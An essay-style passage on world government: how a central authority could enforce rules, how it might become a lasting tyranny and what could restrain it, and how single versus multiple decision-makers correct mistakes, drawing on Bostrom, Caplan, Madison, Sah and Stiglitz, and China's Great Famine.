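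The new Constitution took effect in 1789 and let Congress tax people directly, so it no longer had to persuade thirteen state legislatures to pay. Federal officers collected duties from merchants at the ports and could seize the cargo of anyone who evaded them. By the end of 1791 these duties had brought in about $4.4 million. Peace and economic recovery also contributed to this revenue, as did the states' decision to give up their own import duties.

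Direct taxation also made resistance easier to defeat, because the federal government could enforce the law against the citizens who resisted without having to fight their state. In 1794, farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a federal tax on whiskey. President Washington sent nearly 13,000 militiamen, and the revolt collapsed without a battle.

The founders dealt with reluctant members by ignoring the old rule of unanimity. Once nine states had ratified the Constitution, it took effect among those that had ratified. Rhode Island was still outside in May 1790, when the Senate voted to ban trade with it. It joined eleven days later, by two votes. The threat was a form of outcasting, and it worked because a small state depended on the other twelve for trade.

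Hamilton's remedy works only while people obey the central government's officers when their own state tells them not to. In 1860 and 1861 eleven states left the Union, and most of their white citizens sided with them. The federal government brought those states back only after a four-year war that killed over 600,000 people on the two sides. A world authority that tried to tax Chinese or American companies would face the same difficulty, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The International Criminal Court has only half of Hamilton's remedy, since it judges individuals but needs governments to arrest them.

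### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Technology could make Hobbes's premise about strength true on a much larger scale. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A bomb turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but the physicists who first thought of one had no control over that. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

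His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, that no reliable mechanism solves global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and that people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

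If anyone could make a bomb, Bostrom thinks states would need to stop practically every attempt. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while software looks for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A global authority would also be necessary, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could put everyone else at risk.

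Domestic surveillance would do little if governments themselves were the danger. If a new weapon let whichever state struck first destroy its rival and survive almost unharmed, each government would have a reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. A global authority could ban the weapon and inspect for it, or keep an arsenal of its own to deter cheats. It could also force every state to cut emissions if global warming turned out to be several times worse than scientists expect. It would help little against a technology with a flaw that nobody suspected, because a well-coordinated world would approve that technology too.

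Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time if they waited for such a danger to appear. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is false. He offers no overall verdict on global governance, since he sets aside most of the arguments against it.

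The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In his reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this, whether for guns, germs or computers. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. The lack of such data is a good answer to people who say the danger is already growing, but a weaker answer to Bostrom, whose argument needs only one exceptional invention, which past trends may not predict. But the possibility alone is weak support for watching everyone on Earth, and Bostrom does not estimate how likely such an invention is.

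Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventors do not draw blindly from an urn. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards danger and avoid them. Such a map would help mainly by reducing what a central authority had to watch. Inspecting the few firms that make DNA to order, for example, is far less intrusive than putting a camera on every customer. But someone would still have to keep every state away from the dangerous areas, and the people the map was meant to stop could use it to find them.

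Ćirković also argues that the number of people willing to destroy civilisation is not fixed, and that totalitarian rule may increase it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence about terrorists. The effect on risk might also be small. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the danger from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, the danger would not rise much if totalitarian rule doubled the number.

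Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports a narrower authority than a full world government. Bostrom wants an authority that can prevent great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst environmental disasters, and he says its power need not extend to other subjects. But he accepts that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could prevent these by imposing its will on everyone else in an emergency.

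## How a central authority can become a tyranny, and what restrains it

Even the narrow authority Bostrom has in mind would need enough force to overrule any state, and whoever controlled the authority could use that force for other purposes. To turn it into a lasting tyranny, someone would have to capture it, eliminate its rivals and any refuge for its opponents, and then make sure the regime outlived its founder.

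### From capture to entrenchment

A leader can take over a government without a coup. In January 1933 Germany's president appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor, as the constitution allowed. Within two months, parliament had voted to let his cabinet make laws without it. Its Communist members were under arrest or in hiding at the time of the vote. A leader could take over a world authority in a similar way. Its own generals could also seize it, or a large member state could gradually fill its offices with loyal officials.

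*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes what a totalitarian regime would have to do to last. The regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. Someone who captured a working world government would not need to conquer other countries and would face no foreign army.

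His opponents would also have nowhere to go. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. East Germany shows what they would lose. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped to the West. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) that these departures encouraged those who stayed to protest. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. In earlier decades, however, emigration had helped the regime by removing many of its critics.

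In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a monarchy ruling the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, although he regarded their relations as a state of war unless a federation kept the peace. He also contrasted the peace of a despotism, which weakens everyone, with peace that rests on a balance between lively competitors.

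Faster communications and transport have weakened Kant's argument about distance. If a modern government can apply its laws across the whole planet, it has less reason to become despotic out of weakness, but a despotism that did arise would also be less likely to fall apart.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known modern argument that a world tyranny could last. In a draft he quoted on the blog Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived and asked whether this was inherent or a matter of luck. Nazi Germany lost a war after twelve years. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to terror.

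Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can choose successors who still believe in it. It could preserve their belief by isolating them from freer and richer countries, but then it would fall behind its rivals in technology and military strength. If it lets them learn from abroad, they may stop believing. A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for its future leaders to visit.

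### The same average, but a different risk

An example with invented numbers shows why the absence of outsiders matters so much. Suppose that a free government falls to tyranny with a probability of 1 per cent a year, and that a tyranny ends with a probability of 5 per cent a year. Let s be the share of time that a state spends under tyranny. In the long run, falls and recoveries must balance:

0.01 × (1 − s) = 0.05 × s

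This gives s = 1/6, so if there are many separate states, each spends a sixth of its time under tyranny. A single world state with the same two probabilities does too, so the average person is no worse off under it.

If a world state becomes a tyranny, everyone lives under it. If any state has a one in six chance of being a tyranny at a given moment, that is also the chance that everyone lives under tyranny in a world state, compared with (1/6)¹⁰, about one in 60 million, in a world of ten independent states. Real states are not independent, since wars, depressions and ideologies spread across borders, so the second figure is too low. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in 1922 and only 12 in 1942. Still, the 12 included the United States and Britain, whose armies helped restore democracy in Western Europe.

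If tyrannies end partly because of outsiders, the chance of recovery would be lower than 5 per cent in a world state, which has no outsiders. The table starts from a free world and shows the effect of lowering the chance of recovery while the risk of capture stays at 1 per cent a year.

| Chance each year that the tyranny ends | Chance that the world is under tyranny after 100 years | Share of time under tyranny in the long run |
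|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 52% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 0% | 63% | 100% |

If a world state has a 1 per cent risk of capture each year and cannot recover, its chance of staying free for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, its founders would have to cut the yearly risk of capture to about 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of what the example assumes for an ordinary country.

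In a passage from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, reproduced on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The chapter lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one is left. Caplan admits that these figures are guesses, and the 250-fold difference between the last two depends heavily on his belief that foreign competition brings totalitarian regimes down.

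### Do outsiders end tyrannies?

Caplan's cases give this belief mixed support. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but no invasion forced the Soviet Union or China to relax control. Foreign examples may still have influenced their leaders. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, toured a car factory in Japan in October 1978, two months before his party adopted them. But North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea without collapsing, and its ruling family has passed on power twice.

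Studies of dictators suggest that most have more to fear from their colleagues than from foreigners. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The small number of uprisings is consistent with Caplan's argument in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007) that the economist Ludwig von Mises greatly overestimated how far the threat of revolution disciplines dictators.

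A world tyrant would also have colleagues who could stage a coup, at least as long as machines could not replace his soldiers and officials. But a coup often replaces one dictator with another. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz reported in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that about half of all regime changes in autocracies lead to another autocracy. Counting fallen dictators therefore exaggerates how often people recover their freedom.

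Svolik's count also leaves out indirect foreign influence, such as a lost war or a debt crisis that prompts officers to act. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward found in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (2006) that an autocracy was more likely to become democratic when more of its neighbours were democracies. Shared causes, such as trade or a common patron, may explain some of this pattern, but the pattern fits Caplan's argument better than the coup figures do.

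Foreign powers also keep tyrannies alive. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Both communist governments lost power in 1989, after Moscow made clear it would not intervene again. A world tyranny would have neither an outside enemy nor an outside patron.

Every modern tyranny has had neighbours, and the closest historical parallels to a tyranny without them lasted for very different lengths of time. The Qin dynasty conquered the last of its rival Chinese states in 221 BC and ruled harshly, but rebellions destroyed it within fifteen years. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns severely restricted foreign contact and held power for more than 250 years. Their government fell in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Neither regime had modern surveillance, and the Qin's subjects could remember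 the kingdoms it had conquered.

On this evidence, a world state would probably recover from tyranny less often than separate states do, but it goes too far to call recovery impossible. Most of the data come from ordinary dictatorships, which tolerate some private life and independent organisations, but Caplan's argument is about the rarer regimes that tolerate neither. Three or four cases are too few to establish how those regimes end.

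### Tyranny in a divided world

The opposing argument is that competition between states creates tyrants. In *The Garrison State*, Lasswell (1941) considered a possible world in which "specialists on violence" became the most powerful group. He thought air raids would put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so a government preparing for war would have to organise the whole population. It would suppress rival parties, replace elections with plebiscites and force people to work. It might also equalise incomes somewhat, because people who shared the danger would fight better if they also shared the rewards.

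Lasswell called the garrison state probable rather than inevitable. Taiwan's government kept martial law in place from 1949 to 1987, citing the threat from mainland China, but Taiwan later became a democracy even though the threat remained. The United States also fought the Cold War without becoming a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), attributes this to American hostility towards strong government and to institutions that let opponents of taxes and conscription resist. Military rivalry therefore encourages repression, but domestic politics can restrain it.

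The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares European rulers to gangsters who sell protection. A racketeer charges for protection against a danger he creates himself, and governments have often exaggerated or provoked the foreign threats that justified their taxes. To get money and soldiers to fight rivals, rulers built tax offices and police forces, which they also used against opponents at home.

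Tilly's history also offers a reason to favour rivalry between states. Kings needed taxes to fight wars, so subjects who resisted could sometimes win courts, rights and representative assemblies in return. A world government with no wars to fight would have less excuse for heavy taxes and conscription, but also less need to bargain with the people it governed.

Sovereignty can also protect tyrants. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975, caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people. Vietnam, which the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly attacked, invaded and drove them from power in January 1979. The UN General Assembly then called for foreign forces to leave and let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. A world authority could have removed them earlier, without waiting for a neighbour with its own reasons to invade.

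This is a serious harm of a decentralised world, and people are suffering it now, whereas a world tyranny is hypothetical. In the invented example, an authority that ended local tyrannies faster would reduce the share of people under tyranny in ordinary years but raise the chance that everyone is under one at once. How to weigh these effects depends on how likely the authority is to be captured, and therefore on the restraints its founders can place on it.

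### Wendt's inevitable world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt predicts a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that it will arrive in 100 to 200 years. He counts a common power that enforces the peace as a state, even if existing countries keep much of their identity. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, cites his claim as a sign that world government has returned to mainstream scholarship.

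His argument starts from people's desire to be recognised as equals with rights of their own. They seek this recognition as individuals and as members of nations, and fight when they do not get it. Meanwhile, competition between states makes weapons steadily more destructive, so fighting becomes harder to bear.

Wendt describes five stages on the way to a world state. In a system of enemies, states recognise no rights in one another. When conquest proves too costly, they accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. When these wars also become intolerable, they renounce war. A renegade state could still attack, so they promise to defend one another. But these promises depend on goodwill, and a member could still leave and rearm. Wendt thinks recognition is secure only when a world state can enforce it. He expects the great powers to resist longest, until weapons in the hands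 of weaker states and terrorists threaten them too.

He answers Kant by distinguishing two kinds of world state. One that monopolised force without treating its subjects as equals would be an empire, and he expects its victims to keep trying to break away. One built on mutual recognition would be stable and, he thinks, unlikely to be despotic. He adds that sovereign states already exercise a kind of despotism over foreigners, because they can kill foreigners in war without being accountable to them.

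Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt neglects human choice while relying on it. A world state requires people to decide to recognise one another and give up their armies, and if they can decide otherwise, it is not inevitable. Wendt anticipates this objection, arguing that choices affect how and how quickly a world state forms but not whether it does, since every other arrangement is unstable. But an unstable arrangement need not give way to a world state. States could alternate between alliances and wars indefinitely, or destroy themselves in a nuclear war before a world state forms.

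Wendt's answer on despotism is also less reassuring than it sounds, because he concedes that an empire might survive for some time and his theory sets no limit on how long. The theory assumes that oppressed people will eventually break away, the same assumption about recovery that Caplan disputes.

### Madison, Deudney and the restraints

The American constitution had to give a weak central government the power to enforce its laws and also restrain it. James Madison, who helped design the constitution, wrote in *Federalist* 51 (1788) that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be made to control itself. Unlike Kant, he thought size would help, because a large republic contains so many interests that no single faction can easily form an oppressive majority (*Federalist* 10). This argument would apply even more strongly to a world government, but size protects only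 against majorities, not against a small group that seizes power.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney draws on the same tradition. *The Philadelphian system* (1995) argues that states do not have to choose between anarchy and a hierarchy with one power on top. Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the parts and the centre restrain one another, and his example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. According to a Carnegie Council review of his later book *Bounding Power*, he traces security to restraints on violence, which may be material, such as geographical barriers, or deliberately built by people. Oceans and slow transport once restrained any would-be world ruler. Those barriers are weaker now, so institutions have to provide more of the restraint.

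A narrow mandate is the restraint that weakens an authority least, because it leaves the authority at full strength on the subjects it covers. But somebody has to interpret the mandate, often a court that belongs to the centre. The American constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered extra wheat that Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had grown for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. A narrow purpose can also require sweeping powers. In Bostrom's scenario, an agency might look only for homemade nuclear weapons but would still have a camera and microphone on everyone.

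Madison relied more on dividing power. He called the concentration of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", and he distrusted "parchment barriers", written limits that nothing enforces. He therefore wanted each branch to have the means and the motive to resist the others. *The Long View*, a critical review of *Bounding Power*, objects that dividing power still depends on honest and public-spirited officials, and that many failed states have splendid constitutions. Kant, by contrast, had argued that even "a race of devils" could govern themselves well if they were intelligent, because a good constitution would set their selfish interests against one another.

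Dividing power most often fails as a restraint when the self-interested officials, Kant's devils, stop opposing one another. One party can win every branch, or officials can unite behind a leader in an emergency, as they did in Germany in 1933. Dividing power also widens the enforcement gap if several bodies must agree before the authority can act, because each then has something like a veto. Founders could reduce this problem by requiring joint agreement only for new rules and military force, and leaving inspections and routine fines to a single agency whose decisions courts can overturn.

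An authority whose powers expire has to ask for them again. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king had to keep summoning it if he wanted a disciplined army. The American constitution limits each grant of money for the army to two years. But an expiry date works only if the body that votes on renewal is free to refuse. The law that gave Hitler's cabinet its legislative powers was due to lapse in 1937, and a parliament of his own supporters renewed it.

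Expiry also encourages violators to hold out until the rules lapse. If renewal needs broad agreement, a state that wants to escape a rule only has to block the vote, as Russia and China did with the panel that would have monitored the sanctions on Iran. Renewal by simple majority would reduce this problem, but would also make it easier for a captured authority to extend its own mandate.

Members can also restrain a central authority by controlling its money. When England's Parliament tried this against Charles I, he ruled without it from 1629 and revived old levies that did not need its consent. He recalled it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Parliament's control of taxation therefore worked only when a foreign enemy made the king desperate for money, and a world government would have no such enemy. The restraint would also be weakest against a tyrant with an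 army, who could collect taxes himself. Yet it can leave a lawful authority with too little money to do its work, as it did the American Congress in the 1780s and does the United Nations today.

A right of exit lets members leave before a bad government becomes a tyranny, and the threat of departure may restrain that government. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave each republic the right to secede, but none could use it while Moscow was willing to use force. When Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow imposed a blockade, and the following January Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius. The republics were able to leave in 1991 because the centre was collapsing. Exit therefore depends on the centre being unwilling or unable to stop it.

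A real right to leave would bring back almost all of the enforcement gap in security. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Wendt counts this freedom to leave and rearm among the main reasons collective security is unstable. A world authority could let members leave its courts or its common currency but not its ban on certain weapons. That would preserve enforcement where it matters most, but members could not escape an authority that abused its weapons inspections.

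The strongest restraint is to deny the centre a monopoly of arms. Madison estimated in *Federalist* 46 that the largest standing army the United States could support would have 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that it would face a militia of nearly half a million under the states' command. The federal army stayed smaller than that for decades, and had about 16,000 soldiers in 1860. This dispersal of arms is much of what Deudney admires in the early Union. But it also enabled states to resist a lawful election result, as eleven did. The arrangement had also protected tyranny inside the states, where slaveholders held nearly four million people in 1860.

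In principle, the founders of a world authority could make it stronger than any one violator but weaker than most of its members together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authority has 20 units of force and each of ten states has 5. It could defeat a single state, or three acting together, but not five. The authority could then enforce its rules against isolated violators, but a tyrant in charge of it would face a coalition he could not beat.

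This balance depends on the states uniting in time. Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), models a ruler who can survive as long as one of two groups of citizens supports him. The ruler robs one group and shares the proceeds with the other, and neither group resists alone. A constitution helps if it makes clear to both groups which acts they must resist, even when the other group is the victim. States find it hard to act on behalf of others, as the weak response to many attacks on distant countries has shown.

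The balance also depends on no state being strong enough to defy the centre alone. A state with 25 units could ignore the authority, and a few nuclear weapons might let even a small state do the same. The balance would therefore first require nuclear disarmament, or something close to it, and the nuclear states would have to give up their weapons before knowing whether other states would stand by them against the centre.

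## How mistakes are corrected under one authority and under many

A world authority that respected its members and kept to its mandate could still make bad decisions. How often it did so would depend partly on who had to approve a policy, and the damage would depend on how soon somebody could reverse it.

### Acting alone or needing consent

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) assumes that everyone who judges proposals sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones, and compares two ways of organising these evaluators. In a "polyarchy", a proposal that one evaluator rejects can still go ahead if another approves it, whereas in a "hierarchy" it needs approval at each level.

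Suppose each of two evaluators approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and they make their mistakes independently. If either can approve a proposal alone, a good one fails only when both reject it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A good proposal therefore goes ahead with probability 0.96, and a bad one with probability 0.51. If both must agree, these probabilities fall to 0.64 and 0.09.

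Now let half of all proposals be good. A good one brings a gain of 1 if somebody carries it out, and a bad one causes a loss of L. The average result per proposal is then

One decider: 0.40 − 0.15L

Two who can each act alone: 0.48 − 0.255L

Two who must agree: 0.32 − 0.045L

| Who decides | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Result if L = 0.5 | Result if L = 1 | Result if L = 10 |
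|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 80% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Two who can each act alone | 96% | 51% | 0.35 | 0.23 | −2.07 |
| Two who must agree | 64% | 9% | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.13 |

Independent action is best when bad proposals do little harm, but the ranking reverses at a loss of about 0.76, above which joint consent is best. This threshold depends on how common bad proposals are. If nine in ten were bad, joint consent would be better at any loss above about 0.08.

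When evaluators are equally skilled and err independently, a single decider is never best, whatever their level of skill. Its result is always halfway between the other two, because its approval probability p is the average of 2p − p² (either of two evaluators can approve) and p² (both must). A single decider could still be best if it had better judgement than the others, or if a second opinion cost too much. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add such costs to the comparison.

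They also add committees, which are relevant here because a central authority can use more than one evaluator. Three evaluators who decide by majority vote would approve about 90 per cent of good proposals and 22 per cent of bad ones, which is better than one evaluator on both counts. But people in the same institution tend to read the same reports and fear the same superiors, and if all the evaluators always make the same mistakes, adding more changes nothing. Separate governments can share a mistake too, as most of the rich world did when it returned to the gold standard in the 1920s, but they have more chances to differ.

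When the loss is 10, even joint consent does worse on average than rejecting everything, which yields zero. Requiring four approvals instead of two would turn the average loss into a gain of 0.16. Less than 1 per cent of bad proposals would then pass, but nearly 60 per cent of good ones would fail.

### The unilateralist's curse

Independent action becomes more dangerous as more actors are able to take it. If each of ten actors has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

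1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its model, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of ten estimates is usually too high, even when no actor is selfish or biased. In one example, any of twenty countries can cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits exceed the costs and cools the whole planet.

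They cite the release of rabbits in Australia as a real case. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting because he thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it alone, by asking what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the value is above zero, but if there are four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Few governments will do this calculation, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest leaving the decision to existing laws or to a vote. If six of the ten actors had to approve, the chance of a harmful act would fall from 40 per cent to about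 three in a million. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen actor decide for all ten would reduce it to 5 per cent.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block an act. If each of ten actors has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good act to be harmful, at least one will block it 40 per cent of the time. The Security Council's veto creates this problem even when all its permanent members act in good faith.

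It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the countries able to cool the planet would leave out most of the people affected. It might also favour the project, since countries that thought it a bad idea may never have developed the ability.

The historical record gives some reason to doubt that unilateral action is too common. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971, and most officials with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats this admission as a reason to reject Bostrom and colleagues' advice. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged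 independent action so strongly that the curse may have offset a worse bias against it.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither is supported by a count of cases. The dissidents' record is also a poor guide to acts like cooling the planet, because a country cannot opt out of a cooler climate the way a society can ignore or refute a wrong book.

### What delayed correction in China

The loss L in the first example depends on both the bad policy and how long it lasts. If a policy does damage of 0.5 a year, L is 0.5 when somebody ends it after one year and 10 when it lasts twenty. Independent action is the best of the three rules in the first case and the worst in the second. To end a bad policy, somebody has to notice the damage, be free to report it, and either have the power to change course or persuade those who have it.

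The correction of mistakes broke down in China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, studied 19 provinces and found that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas as a whole still had about 2,330 calories per person per day, almost three times what they estimate people needed to survive. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person, but only during the famine years.

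They attribute this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. As an invented example, suppose the state wants to leave everyone 250 kilograms of grain. It expects one region to harvest 400 kilograms per person and another 300, so it sets quotas of 150 and 50. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the first region keeps 170 kilograms per person and the second keeps 190, so the region with the larger harvest has less to eat.

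Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this system caused 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. They reconstructed harvests from weather and land quality because officials had exaggerated the figures at the time. As another check, they used the 1990 census to see which counties had unusually few survivors born around the famine years. Areas suited to growing grain had fewer, which supports the main finding without relying on official death rates.

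Local people could see that food was running out, but the state had removed most of their means of coping. It had banned private grain stores and private trade, and it stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. Criticism was dangerous even at the top. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, questioned the policy at a party meeting in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who doubted it. The state then collected too much grain from that autumn's harvest.

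Deaths in China's famine peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not respond systematically until the summer. It then let households store and cook their own food again, and sometimes ignored illegal trade in grain. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more than it exported. China has had no famine since, so a centralised government can learn from a disaster, but this one did so after millions of people had died.

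The government was weak as well as centralised, and this was part of the problem. Meng and colleagues attribute the fixed quotas to poor communications and political tension. A modern authority with satellites could measure a harvest without asking local officials, but it would still need someone willing to tell the leader that his policy had caused the shortage.

### How much depends on the leader

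China's economy grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after his death in 1976. The difference could be a coincidence, or the result of changes that would have happened anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) looked for a general pattern in 57 cases where a national leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident. The timing of such deaths, unlike that of elections and coups, has little to do with the economy. The paper compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, to see whether it changed more than usual for that country.

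"Do Leaders Matter?" found that growth changed in some cases after a national leader died in office. It estimates that a leader whose quality is one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there was no legislature or political party. Growth neither rose nor fell on average after a leader's death, so removing an autocrat could help or harm growth unless there is reason to expect a better successor.

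These estimates suggest how much world growth would depend on a single ruler. If 100 separate autocracies of equal size had leaders of unrelated quality, the effects of good and bad leaders would largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of their combined effect on world growth would be 0.21 points, compared with 2.1 under a single autocrat. A ruler one standard deviation worse than average would leave the world nearly a fifth poorer after ten years than an average one would. This extrapolates from ordinary countries well beyond the evidence, but the averaging would apply to any effect that varies between leaders.

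Studies of growth across countries find a similar spread. *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) found that both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. Caplan's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports Almeida and Ferreira's estimate that the variance of growth was 4.5 times larger in dictatorships, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large. One possible cause is how officials choose other officials. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that the quality of managers varies more over time when few people control appointments, because those few fill the whole system with managers about as capable as themselves.

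Autocracies are also poorer on average, depend more on oil and more often publish false statistics, all of which could widen the spread. Nor does fast growth prove that a ruler means well, since a self-interested leader may promote growth and neglect other kinds of development (*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, 2025).

In correcting mistakes, the length of a failure matters more than its spread. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* (2023), an International Monetary Fund working paper, links autocracy to longer collapses in output. The type of autocracy seems to matter too. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, finds that autocracies built around one person grow more slowly than those with stronger institutions.

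This evidence compares autocracies with democracies in a world of many states, so it bears only indirectly on how many states there should be. The growth studies are a stronger argument against concentrating power in one person than against having one authority. A world authority with a free press, a legislature and elections might correct its mistakes about as well as a democracy does. But if those restraints failed, no other government would be following a different policy.

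### Whether division helped Europe innovate

The best-known historical argument for having many centres of power concerns Europe. Rome once ruled about four in five Europeans, and no later state came close. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth became possible because no one rebuilt an empire on that scale. In his account, competing rulers had to tolerate merchants and adopt useful inventions, and no single court could suppress an idea everywhere.

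Christopher Columbus is a standard example. The king of Portugal turned down his plan to reach Asia by sailing west, so he went to Spain, whose rulers eventually paid for the voyage in 1492. In China, by contrast, the Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and there was no rival Chinese ruler to continue them.

The story fits Sah and Stiglitz's model, though not quite as its tellers intend. The Portuguese experts were right about the geography. Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and would have died at sea if the Americas had not been in the way. His voyage led to conquest and epidemics that killed most of the people who already lived in the Americas. Because Europe was divided, somebody could approve a plan that others had rejected, but whether that was an advantage depends on whether their losses are counted.

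Thinkers also benefited from being able to move to another country. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in exile in Paris, and returned to England when the book made him enemies among the royalists and the French clergy. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr stresses that such thinkers belonged to a community of scholars who wrote to one another across borders. Without that community, an idea that survived in one country might not have spread to others.

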